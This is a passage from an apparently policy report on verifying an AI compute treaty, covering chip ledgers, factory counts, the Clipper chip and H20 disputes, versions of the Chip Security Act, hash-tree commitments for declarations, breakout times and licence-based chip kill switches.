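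Because the suppliers are separate, inspectors can also check one factory's count against another's. If a packaging plant receives 800,000 memory stacks in a quarter and each accelerator needs eight, the plant can make at most 100,000 accelerators. If it declares 97,000 finished and 2,000 rejected, it still has to account for 8,000 stacks, enough for 1,000 accelerators. Inspectors could repeat the calculation with logic dies. To hide chips, the plant would need matching false records from its suppliers.

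Epoch AI already makes a rougher version of this comparison without access to the plants. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, of packaging from reported capacity, and of memory from suppliers' disclosures, then calculates how much of each the known AI chips used. Inspectors at the plants could use delivery records instead of estimates.

Rejects are the weak point in this balance. Some chips fail in packaging or testing, and a plant that overstated its failure rate by one percentage point could divert 1,000 of every 100,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to identify the rejects and watch them being destroyed, as they would at a data centre.

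China's production is a harder test because it depends less on foreign factories. It is a small share of the world's output, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output for the year at between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States, according to the Hudson Institute. The B300 is a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip than the H100. The difference between the low and high estimates is 98,000 B300-equivalents, enough for more than 6,000 clusters above MIRI's threshold.

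Outsiders also know least about Huawei. Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Huawei's sales from which to work out the number of chips, and it warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, so inspectors could learn part of what Huawei could build from the records of the three big memory firms. Those records would be less useful if Chinese firms made more memory themselves. For a reliable count, Beijing would have to admit inspectors to its own chip plants. A ledger needs the same kind of consent at data centres, but there are far fewer chip plants to inspect.

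Koopmanschap and Barten think secret plants can't make frontier chips today because the plants that make them are too large and complex. They expect this to hold for some years, but less so if the treaty's threshold falls, since simpler chips would then be enough for a violation. They assume that each country enforces the rules at home and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

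A more basic limit of factory counting is that it misses chips sold before inspectors arrive. Because the stock is growing fast, delay leaves many more chips uncounted. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing capacity at the end of that year had been added during the year. A factory record started at the beginning of 2025 would have covered all of that new capacity. Before governments agree on anything else, they could require manufacturers to keep such records.

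### Building the first inventory

Sales records are the obvious starting point for the older chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Declarations from these five companies would cover most of the stock, and inspectors could check them against the companies' purchase records. The other 29%, almost 6 million H100-equivalents, has far more owners.

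Manufacturers' records often don't identify a chip's final owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Investigators would have to follow the chips from there through any resellers. Governments can compel companies to disclose information that Epoch AI has to estimate, so they should be able to trace many more chips. But they can't trace chips past a reseller that has closed, kept poor records or lied.

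An amnesty would help persuade owners who fear punishment to declare their chips. For a fixed period, anyone could declare chips without penalty for how they got them, and afterwards holding undeclared chips would be an offence. Owners might still keep quiet if declaring their chips meant losing them. Buying out even a cluster of 17 H100s would cost roughly $530,000, so governments might do better to let owners keep using their chips after the chips are moved to a shared site, as MIRI's draft proposes.

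The chips smuggled into China would make an amnesty politically awkward. Epoch AI notes that selling them isn't illegal there, so their owners have little to fear from Chinese law. But declaring them could expose their suppliers to American prosecution and their owners to sanctions. Washington would have to promise not to use the ledger for export enforcement, and perhaps accept that the chips stay where they are, which would reward smuggling. Without that promise, Chinese owners would have good reason to leave several hundred thousand H100-equivalents off the ledger.

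An amnesty doesn't help when a government is itself hiding chips, so the treaty's parties would also want information from insiders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and note that such methods have strong precedents. These methods work better when more people know the secret. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that someone comes forward is about 98% at a site with 200 staff but only 18% at a site with ten. The 2% is invented, and fear of the state would lower it for everyone at once. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful for finding large hidden sites, which is also where satellites work best.

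Some gap would remain after all this, as it did for a time in South Africa's uranium accounts. It would shrink as hidden chips wear out, because if the factory count is sound, their owner can't replace them without drawing on chips that are on the ledger. But algorithms may improve faster than the chips wear out. At the rate MIRI's drafters cite, the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of nine in two years, so a hidden cluster that lost half its chips in that time could still do four and a half times as much as when it was new.

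## Disputes over back doors and kill switches

Owners who fear that a foreigner can access their chips remotely have a reason to keep them off the ledger. Governments and companies have already fought over devices that report to an outsider or might accept commands from one, first telephones in the 1990s and, since 2025, AI chips.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government split a copy of it between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and decrypt its calls. Critics called this a back door, although the government had disclosed it.

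At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its identity number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators needed this block to decrypt the call, so the receiving chip rejected any block with a wrong 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that 16 bits were too few, because a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 65,536 attempts (2^16) on average, or about 42 minutes at 38 milliseconds an attempt on the prototype card he tested. The call then still had the government's strong encryption, but investigators could not use the block to decrypt it.

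Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the chip, and few people bought phones that used it. Foreign customers had little reason to want equipment that American investigators could tap, and anyone could get encryption software that didn't give investigators access. By 1996 the government had largely abandoned the plan.

Buyers did not accept the Clipper chip even though its built-in access was disclosed, so writing a remote switch into a treaty may not make it acceptable either. But Clipper exposed what people said on the phone, and a location check exposes much less. Clipper's customers could also easily buy something else, while buyers of the fastest AI chips have few alternatives.

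### China's summons over the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025, and in mid-July Nvidia said the government had assured it of new licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

The regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. As grounds, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. It published no test results, code or description of a particular flaw.

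Neither ground is evidence about the H20 itself, because both concern what Washington might require or what engineers could build. The worry about future chips was reasonable, though. Transformer reported that the White House's AI Action Plan, released earlier that month, called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. A bill in Congress would have made it compulsory.

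Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that chips should not have such features, because hackers and hostile governments would find and use them, and he cited Clipper as a lesson. He also rejected the comparison between a kill switch and the "find my phone" function, which he described as optional software under the user's control. He wrote that a kill switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that the user could not control.

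The Chinese regulator had asked Nvidia to prove that the H20 had no back door. Nvidia could open its firmware to a Chinese laboratory, but the chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a clean result would cover only what the laboratory thought to look for. Showing that a remote connection exists is easier. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus and reported that the manufacturer could reach its control systems remotely to update the software. In theory, Yutong could use that access to stop the bus. Ruter reported no misuse, but it described a specific channel that other engineers could check. The regulator did not do this for the H20. The Norwegian case also shows that suspicion of foreign hardware is not limited to China.

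China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, because it wants its companies to buy domestic accelerators. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Outsiders can't tell how much of the dispute was about security and how much was about industrial policy or trade bargaining.

Reuters reported that month that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch diversion to China. This gave Beijing a better reason for suspicion, though it had nothing to do with Nvidia's design. A host that learned of the tracking would want to search the packaging and the server as well as the chip.

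### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

Much of this argument stems from the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025. Its text has changed so much that a claim about it can be roughly right for one version and wrong for another. The table compares the original, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), with two later versions by Huizenga, its House sponsor: *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). "Commerce" is the US Commerce Department.

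| Provision | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Exported chips must have location verification | A security mechanism must permit location verification | A security mechanism must show whether chips have gone to a country of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after an initial study |
| Permitted means | Not listed | Site audits, company certifications, timed location checks or others | The same, or combinations of them |
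| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Further mechanisms | A study; Commerce must then require those it finds appropriate | A study; Commerce must then require the improvements it identifies | Repeated studies; Commerce may then require improvements |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | No duty to require one | No duty to require one |

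The June text has the least demanding location requirement. Exporters would have to establish only that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern", not where it is. The term covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others Commerce adds.

A site audit or inventory could satisfy the Act's main duty without any signal from the chip. The drafters therefore treat counting chips in person as a possible substitute for timing the chips' replies, at least for export control. That is encouraging for a ledger checked by inspectors, but Commerce would choose the method and could vary it by region and company, for example by accepting audits in Norway while requiring timed checks in Malaysia.

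The certifications are also stricter than they look. An American company would state that all its chips are accounted for, and Commerce would accept the statement only if the company kept continuous, secure control of the chips. The June text extends that control to repair and disposal. It calls these statements "attestations", although they come from companies rather than chips. It also lets Commerce accept statements from other organisations it considers reliable. A foreign operator that Commerce did not trust would have to admit auditors or accept electronic checks.

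The reporting duty has become weaker. Under the first two versions, a licence holder would have to tell Commerce promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached another user or had been tampered with. Under the June text, Commerce may leave this duty out of its final rule. If Commerce does require reports, a failed check would trigger one after the licence holder has had a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. Such a rule could catch cases the licence holder does not suspect, but a broken network link could also trigger a report.

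All three versions also let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current user of each. This would be a kind of ledger, but a single government would hold it and it wouldn't include a chip's status. Huizenga's August draft still contains a bracketed drafter's note: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June version gives examples of what companies must report but doesn't specify how detailed a location must be or how often it must be updated.

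### Whether the Act provides for a switch

No version of the Act requires remote shutdown, although Chinese state media claimed in August 2025 that the Act provides for it. The May text, which was still the official bill at the time, came closest because it could have led to such a requirement. It would have ordered Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A method that cut a smuggled chip's speed to 1% of normal would fit that description. If Commerce then found the method appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years, with no further vote in Congress.

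State media may also have had an earlier plan in mind. Shortly before the bill's introduction, Representative Bill Foster, one of its Democratic sponsors, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill required tracking but made blocking unlicensed chips only a possible subject of study.

The sponsors then moved away from a switch. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, contains a clause on kill switches, and Huizenga's August text omits the study of modified functionality. The draft was not yet the official bill, so Chinese commentators who relied on the original were consistent with the published record but not with the sponsors' new position.

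The Act does not forbid a kill switch either. Its rule of construction tells officials and courts how to interpret it. Under the June text of that rule, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality. Its two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that backs the bill, uses the word "ensures" for the rule, which is stronger than the actual wording.

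A law that doesn't direct an official to do something may still permit it. The June text lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studies that must cover any method the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The Act also leaves the department's other export powers unchanged. A chip company could argue in court that Congress had clearly shown its dislike of kill switches, citing the instruction to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Its case would be much easier if the Act said that the Secretary may not require a kill switch.

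This clause therefore does not give foreign governments a firm promise. Congress could add one by changing a few words, but a later Congress could reverse the change.

### What the industry objected to

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill. Its president, John Neuffer, objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). The H20 dispute gives that warning some support, because a mere proposal for tracking had helped a foreign regulator cast doubt on a chip already on sale.

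The objection to on-chip mechanisms fits the original bill better than the later versions. From August 2025, Huizenga's text allowed audits and certifications and did not oblige Commerce to require hardware-based location checks. The June 2026 text has a similar limit for location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware. But the timed checks it permits would still need secure software or firmware on the chip, so exporters could not assume Commerce would let them avoid on-chip methods altogether.

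In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked the House committee considering the bill to wait until the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, had evaluated the methods together. The June text partly meets this request. Before issuing its rule, Commerce would have to consult companies and outside experts, analyse the costs and report to Congress within 210 days. But the study could more easily affect which methods Commerce chooses than whether it must choose any.

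Foster's account suggests that Nvidia was less doubtful in private. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said in technical discussions that they could meet the bill's requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also said he hadn't asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was feasible. His account is weak evidence because it relies on his memory of a private conversation, and particularly because it supports a bill he sponsors.

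Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. The company was already promoting the monitoring of chip fleets when its trade association called the bill's methods untested. Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, which makes it hard to argue that nobody can estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. The industry's more serious doubt was whether the method would work against an owner who tries to defeat it, and Nvidia's decision doesn't settle that.

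The requirement also weakens the distinction in Reber's post, which defended optional software under the user's control. Nvidia has not contradicted its statement on kill switches, but it now requires some customers to accept monitoring that it had defended as voluntary.

Nvidia changed its tone on export limits at about the same time. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the company as open to supporting limits on sales to American adversaries. Infobae reports that as recently as October, Nvidia had called the known diversion of chips negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia confirmed that he was again its president,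 chief executive and a director.

### The Act in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), that version could rely on location trackers, legal attestations or on-site audits. The office estimates that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, and would spend $12 million by 2031.

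Those ten people would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The $12 million estimate covers only part of the cost of keeping track of America's exported chips. It doesn't include a force of inspectors. It also leaves out most of what companies would spend on the security mechanisms, because the budget office doesn't count conditions for an export licence as a mandate on business.

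Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often use it to carry measures that might stall on their own. Huizenga offered his June text as an amendment to the House version. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported, citing several sources, that the Senate version would include the Act and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

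By November the Senate version included all three bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but not endorsed them. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said he would work to keep them in the final bill.

Unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval in early December, after House and Senate leaders had given theirs. This removed the last obstacle to including the bills, which the sources said had changed little. Eastland says the Chip Security Act is set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which suggests that audits survived as an alternative.

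At that point, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill. The Act was likely to become law, but its wording on kill switches could still differ from the June version. If the June deadlines survive and the president signs the bill at the end of December, Commerce will have to send Congress its first report by late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Enhanced mechanisms from the first follow-up study could become compulsory as late as the end of 2030.

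### Foster's plan for licensed chips

The Chip Security Act would let officials learn that a chip was not where it should be, but not disable it. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the Act left out.

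Such licences would amount to a remote switch, and its strength would depend on how often a chip has to check its licence. If a chip checks only once, when it is installed, the issuer could not use the licence to disable it later. A chip that needs a new licence every month would stop within weeks if a political dispute, a network failure or a mistake at the issuing office prevented renewal.

Foster's plan also makes it harder to reassure foreign governments about the present Act. He is one of the Act's sponsors, and he has said that location checks are not enough and that he wants control over the chips' operation next. He can't enact this alone, and the committee voted unanimously for a bill that doesn't include it. But officials in Beijing who suspect that tracking is a first step towards a kill switch can now cite his statement as evidence.

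### How Washington and Beijing read a location check

Suppose a chip in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. An American official sees an inventory check, since such a fast reply shows that the chip is not in China. A Chinese official may see a foreign server that can locate a machine inside a data centre. If the chip's manufacturer runs that server and also approves the chip's software updates, the Chinese official may wonder what else the server could make the chip do.

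Removing the location check wouldn't end the worry about a hidden switch, because the manufacturer would still control the updates. A host that feared updates more than location checks would need the right to inspect, delay or refuse updates.

The disputes provide little evidence of what China would accept in a mutual treaty. The H20 summons followed American proposals aimed largely at keeping chips out of China. The June text also doesn't require Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, so American data centres could escape the checks that foreign ones face. Beijing has not had to respond to an offer to let Chinese inspectors count accelerators in Texas and American inspectors count them in Guizhou.

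China might reject location checks even on those terms, or it might accept them because they would also apply to the United States. It might object more to foreign inspectors in its data centres than to a timed signal. It already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, but it may guard its largest AI sites much more closely. American lawmakers have voted for a bill to monitor chips abroad, but they did not have to decide whether they would open data centres at home to Chinese inspectors.

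## What the ledger reveals and what a switch would add

Chinese inspectors counting accelerators in Texas would learn things that the US government normally keeps secret, and American inspectors in Guizhou would learn as much about China's secrets. Without a remote switch, each government would also have to accept that it could not turn off the other's chips if it caught the other cheating.

### What a rival would learn

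A chip ledger has almost the same three fields as a declaration that the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 1997, in which nuclear powers would exchange the location, type and status of every nuclear explosive device. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) cites this as the kind of disclosure that states find hard to make, because it tells an adversary where their forces are.

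Suppose the ledger lists 8,000 accelerators at an air-force site, and in spring another 4,000 there change from "stored" to "installed". A rival would learn how much computing the air force has and that it is about to use more. The ledger would also reveal companies' secrets. If 100,000 new H100s reach one company's data centre in March, competitors could work out that the company could finish a run of 10^26 operations about a month after switching them on. A power company negotiating with the chips' owner would know how badly the owner needed electricity.

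The ledger also gives other parties the locations they would need to bomb a host's chips. Philippe and colleagues described a similar problem for North Korea, which would have to give the United States a map of its nuclear sites before it knew if the talks would succeed. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* notes that gathering chips at declared sites would make it easier for other parties to destroy them if a government persisted in breaking the treaty. The treaty's drafters count this as an advantage, but a host might not. They also chose not to recommend that the sites be far from cities.

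A ledger would reveal more about small and military sites, and about how many chips each building holds, than about the largest commercial data centres, since Epoch AI has already mapped 86 sites from public sources. It would not record what the chips compute, which is even more sensitive. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government would guard those records as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

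### Rounding, delay and closed rooms

A host could disclose less by rounding its figures. If it rounded each site's total to the nearest thousand, it would report 20,000 chips for any site with 19,500 to 20,499. Inspectors who counted 19,500 could not tell whether 999 chips had gone missing, and 999 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. It would be better to give the inspectorate exact figures in confidence and everyone else rounded ones. Other governments could not then compare the exact figures with their own intelligence, but this is a smaller drawback.

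Delay protects companies' plans, because plans lose value with time. Competitors gain little from learning that a company installed 100,000 chips a year ago. Nuclear experts have also considered delay. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* lists a 2017 paper by Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers on "deferred verification" of declared stocks of weapons material. With chips, though, delaying reports to the inspectorate itself would be risky, because 10,000 listed H100s could complete about 30 runs of 10^24 operations in 90 days.

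Managed access, which chemical inspectors already use, lets the host cover screens and close some rooms. Covering screens doesn't hinder a ledger check, because inspectors need only the chips' identities. Closing rooms can make missing chips much harder to detect. If the example site's 20,000 chips are spread over ten halls and inspectors may enter eight picked at random, there is a 20% chance that they never enter a hall from which the host has taken 200 chips. When they can sample the whole site, the chance of missing the removal is 5%. If the host chooses which two halls to close, it can remove every chip from them without the inspectors detecting it.

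### A list behind a single code

The host could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its list. This relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find two texts with the same code.

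If the host hashed the whole ledger at once, it would have to reveal every entry to prove that any one of them was in it. Philippe and colleagues therefore use a hash tree. The host hashes each entry separately, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. It publishes only that code.

The toy version below combines two numbers by squaring the first, adding seven times the second, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check the results with a calculator. For each of the four entries, the host combines the number of chips at one site with a secret random number.

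| Site | Chips | Random number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 481 | 985 |
| B | 3,000 | 126 | 963 |
| C | 800 | 350 | 382 |
| D | 12,000 | 217 | 821 |

The host then combines the codes for A and B (985 and 963) to get 903, and those for C and D (382 and 821) to get 127. It combines 903 and 127 to get 752, which it publishes.

Months later, inspectors arrive at site D. The host gives them the entry (12,000 chips), its random number (217), the code for C (382) and the joint code for A and B (903). The inspectors calculate:

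1. 12,000 and 217 give 821.
2. 382 and 821 give 127.
3. 903 and 127 give 752, which matches the published code.

They now know the host committed to 12,000 chips before the visit, and they can start counting. They have learned nothing about how many chips A, B and C have. If the host had since removed 300 chips and claimed its list had always said 11,700, the last step would have given 438.

The random numbers prevent an inspector from working out site C's chip count by trying every plausible number until one produces its code. The toy rule is useless as protection because it has only 997 possible codes, so a cheat could soon find a random number that made 11,700 match the code. Real hash codes usually have 256 bits. Philippe and colleagues estimate that finding two entries with the same code by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, which no computer could complete.

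Researchers sometimes break hash functions, as they did with the older SHA-1. Each side can guard against this by choosing a function it trusts and combining the two, so that a cheat would have to break both. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes a similar tree for tracking warheads, includes the same precaution.

### What a commitment costs inspectors

The tree scales easily. A national ledger with 2 million chips would need 21 rounds of pairing. To open one line, the host would reveal that line and 21 codes totaling 672 bytes. Opening the nationwide sample of 2,992 lines described earlier would reveal 0.15% of the ledger.

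The sampled lines would still reveal a good deal. With 100 sites of equal size, about 30 of the lines would come from each, so the inspectors would learn where every site was. They could also estimate each site's size by counting its lines, typically to within about 20%. A host that wanted to avoid revealing all its sites at once would have to open them to inspectors one by one. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea would prefer to choose the order itself, perhaps beginning with sites the Americans already knew. A host that chose the order could leave a false entry until last. If inspectors instead picked ten of the 100 sites at random each year, they would have a 10% chance of reaching a single false site in the first year.

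An unopened list is also hard to check for completeness, because a host can just as easily commit to a false one. Philippe and colleagues have a partial answer. They divide a map of North Korea into 151,200 rectangles, each about a mile on each side, and give every rectangle a place in the tree, even the empty ones. If the United States spots something suspicious by satellite, it names the rectangle, and North Korea has to show whether its list includes a site there. If the list doesn't include one, inspectors visit.

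China would need roughly 3.6 million such rectangles, which a computer could easily handle. But a rectangle in Shanghai could contain thousands of buildings, and the other side would first need a reason to suspect one. A chip ledger could instead have a line for every serial number. Inspectors could take a number from a factory's sales records and ask the host to open the matching line, which would show whether the host had declared the chip.

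A ledger also changes every day, so one commitment isn't enough. Philippe and colleagues suggest a signed commitment for each period that includes a hash of the one before. A host that sent a new commitment every week could not rewrite March's entries in June. Including a fresh random number from the inspectorate would prove that the host had not prepared the commitment long in advance.

The idea predates the 2019 paper. Glaser and Philippe proposed it in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) for countries reluctant to declare how many warheads they have. In the *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, a country that limits its missiles commits to a list of silos. Public random numbers then select which ones it must show to satellites as empty.

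Research applying commitments to AI data centres has concentrated on what the chips do. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable between a cluster and the outside world and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could later ask for any part of the traffic, and the operator would send the original data to a secure facility for checking. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes that auditors draw random samples from records the operator has already committed to. Both schemes would complement a ledger because they could help check for forbidden training on chips that never leave their racks.

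### How quickly listed chips could break a limit

Commitments and sampling can prove that a host cheated, but the proof may come too late. For chips that are already on the ledger and ready to run, breakout time is simple to calculate:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of top speed achieved)

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would perform 3.96 × 10^17 operations a second and take about 29 days to reach the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft forbids. The two right-hand columns give the chance that at least one inspection falls within such a run if inspectors come on random dates.

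| Listed H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | Four visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 28% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 292 days | 3% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 0.3% | 4% |

The runs would be about two and a half times faster with the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation that MIRI's drafters assume. Even an inspector on site would recognise a violation only if the hall was supposed to be off or he could tell what the chips were computing.

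Visits can therefore interrupt a run at a small site, but not at a large one. Even if inspectors lived beside a site with 100,000 chips and checked it once a day, most seven-hour runs would start and finish between checks, and the inspectors would find a broken seal the next morning.

The treaty's limit matters as much as how often inspectors visit. If the treaty banned only runs above 10^26 operations, a site with 10,000 chips would need most of a year to exceed the limit, so monthly visits would come in time. MIRI's lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but gives inspectors a hundredth of the time.

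Another way to gain time is to make idle chips slower to restart. The host could remove the network cables and power supplies from an idle hall and store them under seal at another site. If refitting them took a month, 100,000 chips would need a month and seven hours to reach 10^24 operations, and inspectors visiting every two weeks would find the refitting under way. Removing parts would be impractical for chips that the treaty allows to run.

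### How an expiring licence works

A remote switch should be much faster. It could be a shutdown command, but a host can easily block one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in unknown places. Most designs therefore have the chip stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission. This is called an offline licence because the chip needs no connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that the licence could arrive on physical media, and they call the system a "controllable pause button".

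Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version for existing chips that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator returns a small signed file with that number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key. It also checks that the file is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
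4. It records the licence as used and starts work, subtracting each clock cycle from the allowance.
5. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so this allowance would last about six days. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 2.2 × 10^25 operations, 22 times the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft. For a site of that size to stay below the limit after the regulator stopped issuing licences, each chip's allowance could last no longer than seven hours.

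If the allowance were seven hours, an overnight fault at the licensing office could stop every data centre that depended on it. Licences in Petrie's 2025 design last days, so that owners have time to restore communications after a network failure. A licence therefore works well for stopping a run of several weeks on 100,000 chips, but poorly for one that takes hours.

The 2025 design also makes licences harder to bypass. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each circuit generates a random number and allows that operation only after it receives a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

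### Arguments for a switch

If the chips in a hidden hall need licences that the host can't request without admitting that they exist, the chips will stop working even if nobody finds them. No inspection, seal or camera can do this. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend periodic authorisation and chips that lock after tampering as a supplement to export controls. They claim only that these measures would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain.

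The advantage applies only to chips with a licensing mechanism. Owners of older chips would have to install new firmware, and a government hiding chips would not ask its staff to do so. Petrie (2024) estimates that a firmware version could be ready within a year and a hardware version in two to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take another four years after development to become widespread. Until then, licences could not stop the chips most likely to be missing from the ledger.

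Licences would also make inspections more effective. Under Petrie's 2024 scheme, a regulator that found chips missing during a random visit could stop issuing licences for them, whereas inspectors under a plain ledger could only report the loss.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that countries would be more willing to cooperate if a treaty could be enforced, because each would be more confident that the others were complying. Governments that think everyone else will cheat have little reason to limit themselves. But the argument depends on who controls the licences, because a switch over a government's own chips would reduce the confidence it gains from a switch over its rival's.

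### Hacking, abuse and refusal

The scheme's security depends on a few signing keys. A thief could use one to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places, though each extra copy of a key makes it easier to steal as well as harder to destroy.

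Owners could also hoard licences before a dispute, or exploit a flaw in one firmware release for as long as their chips accepted that release. Under a treaty, the opponent would be the host state, which would be harder to stop than the opponents these designs mainly assume. Petrie's 2025 paper is chiefly about stopping a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a state openly unlocking its own chips as a more ambitious case.

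Abuse worries governments more than hacking does. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls the tracking and remote disabling of chips an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He compares it to the rumour that American F-35 fighter jets have a kill switch. The jets have no such switch, but allies still worry because Washington can withhold the parts, software updates and intelligence the jets need. AI chips that could be disabled remotely would have a real kill switch. Representative Foster's plan to write compulsory operating licences into American law would give allies a concrete reason to worry.

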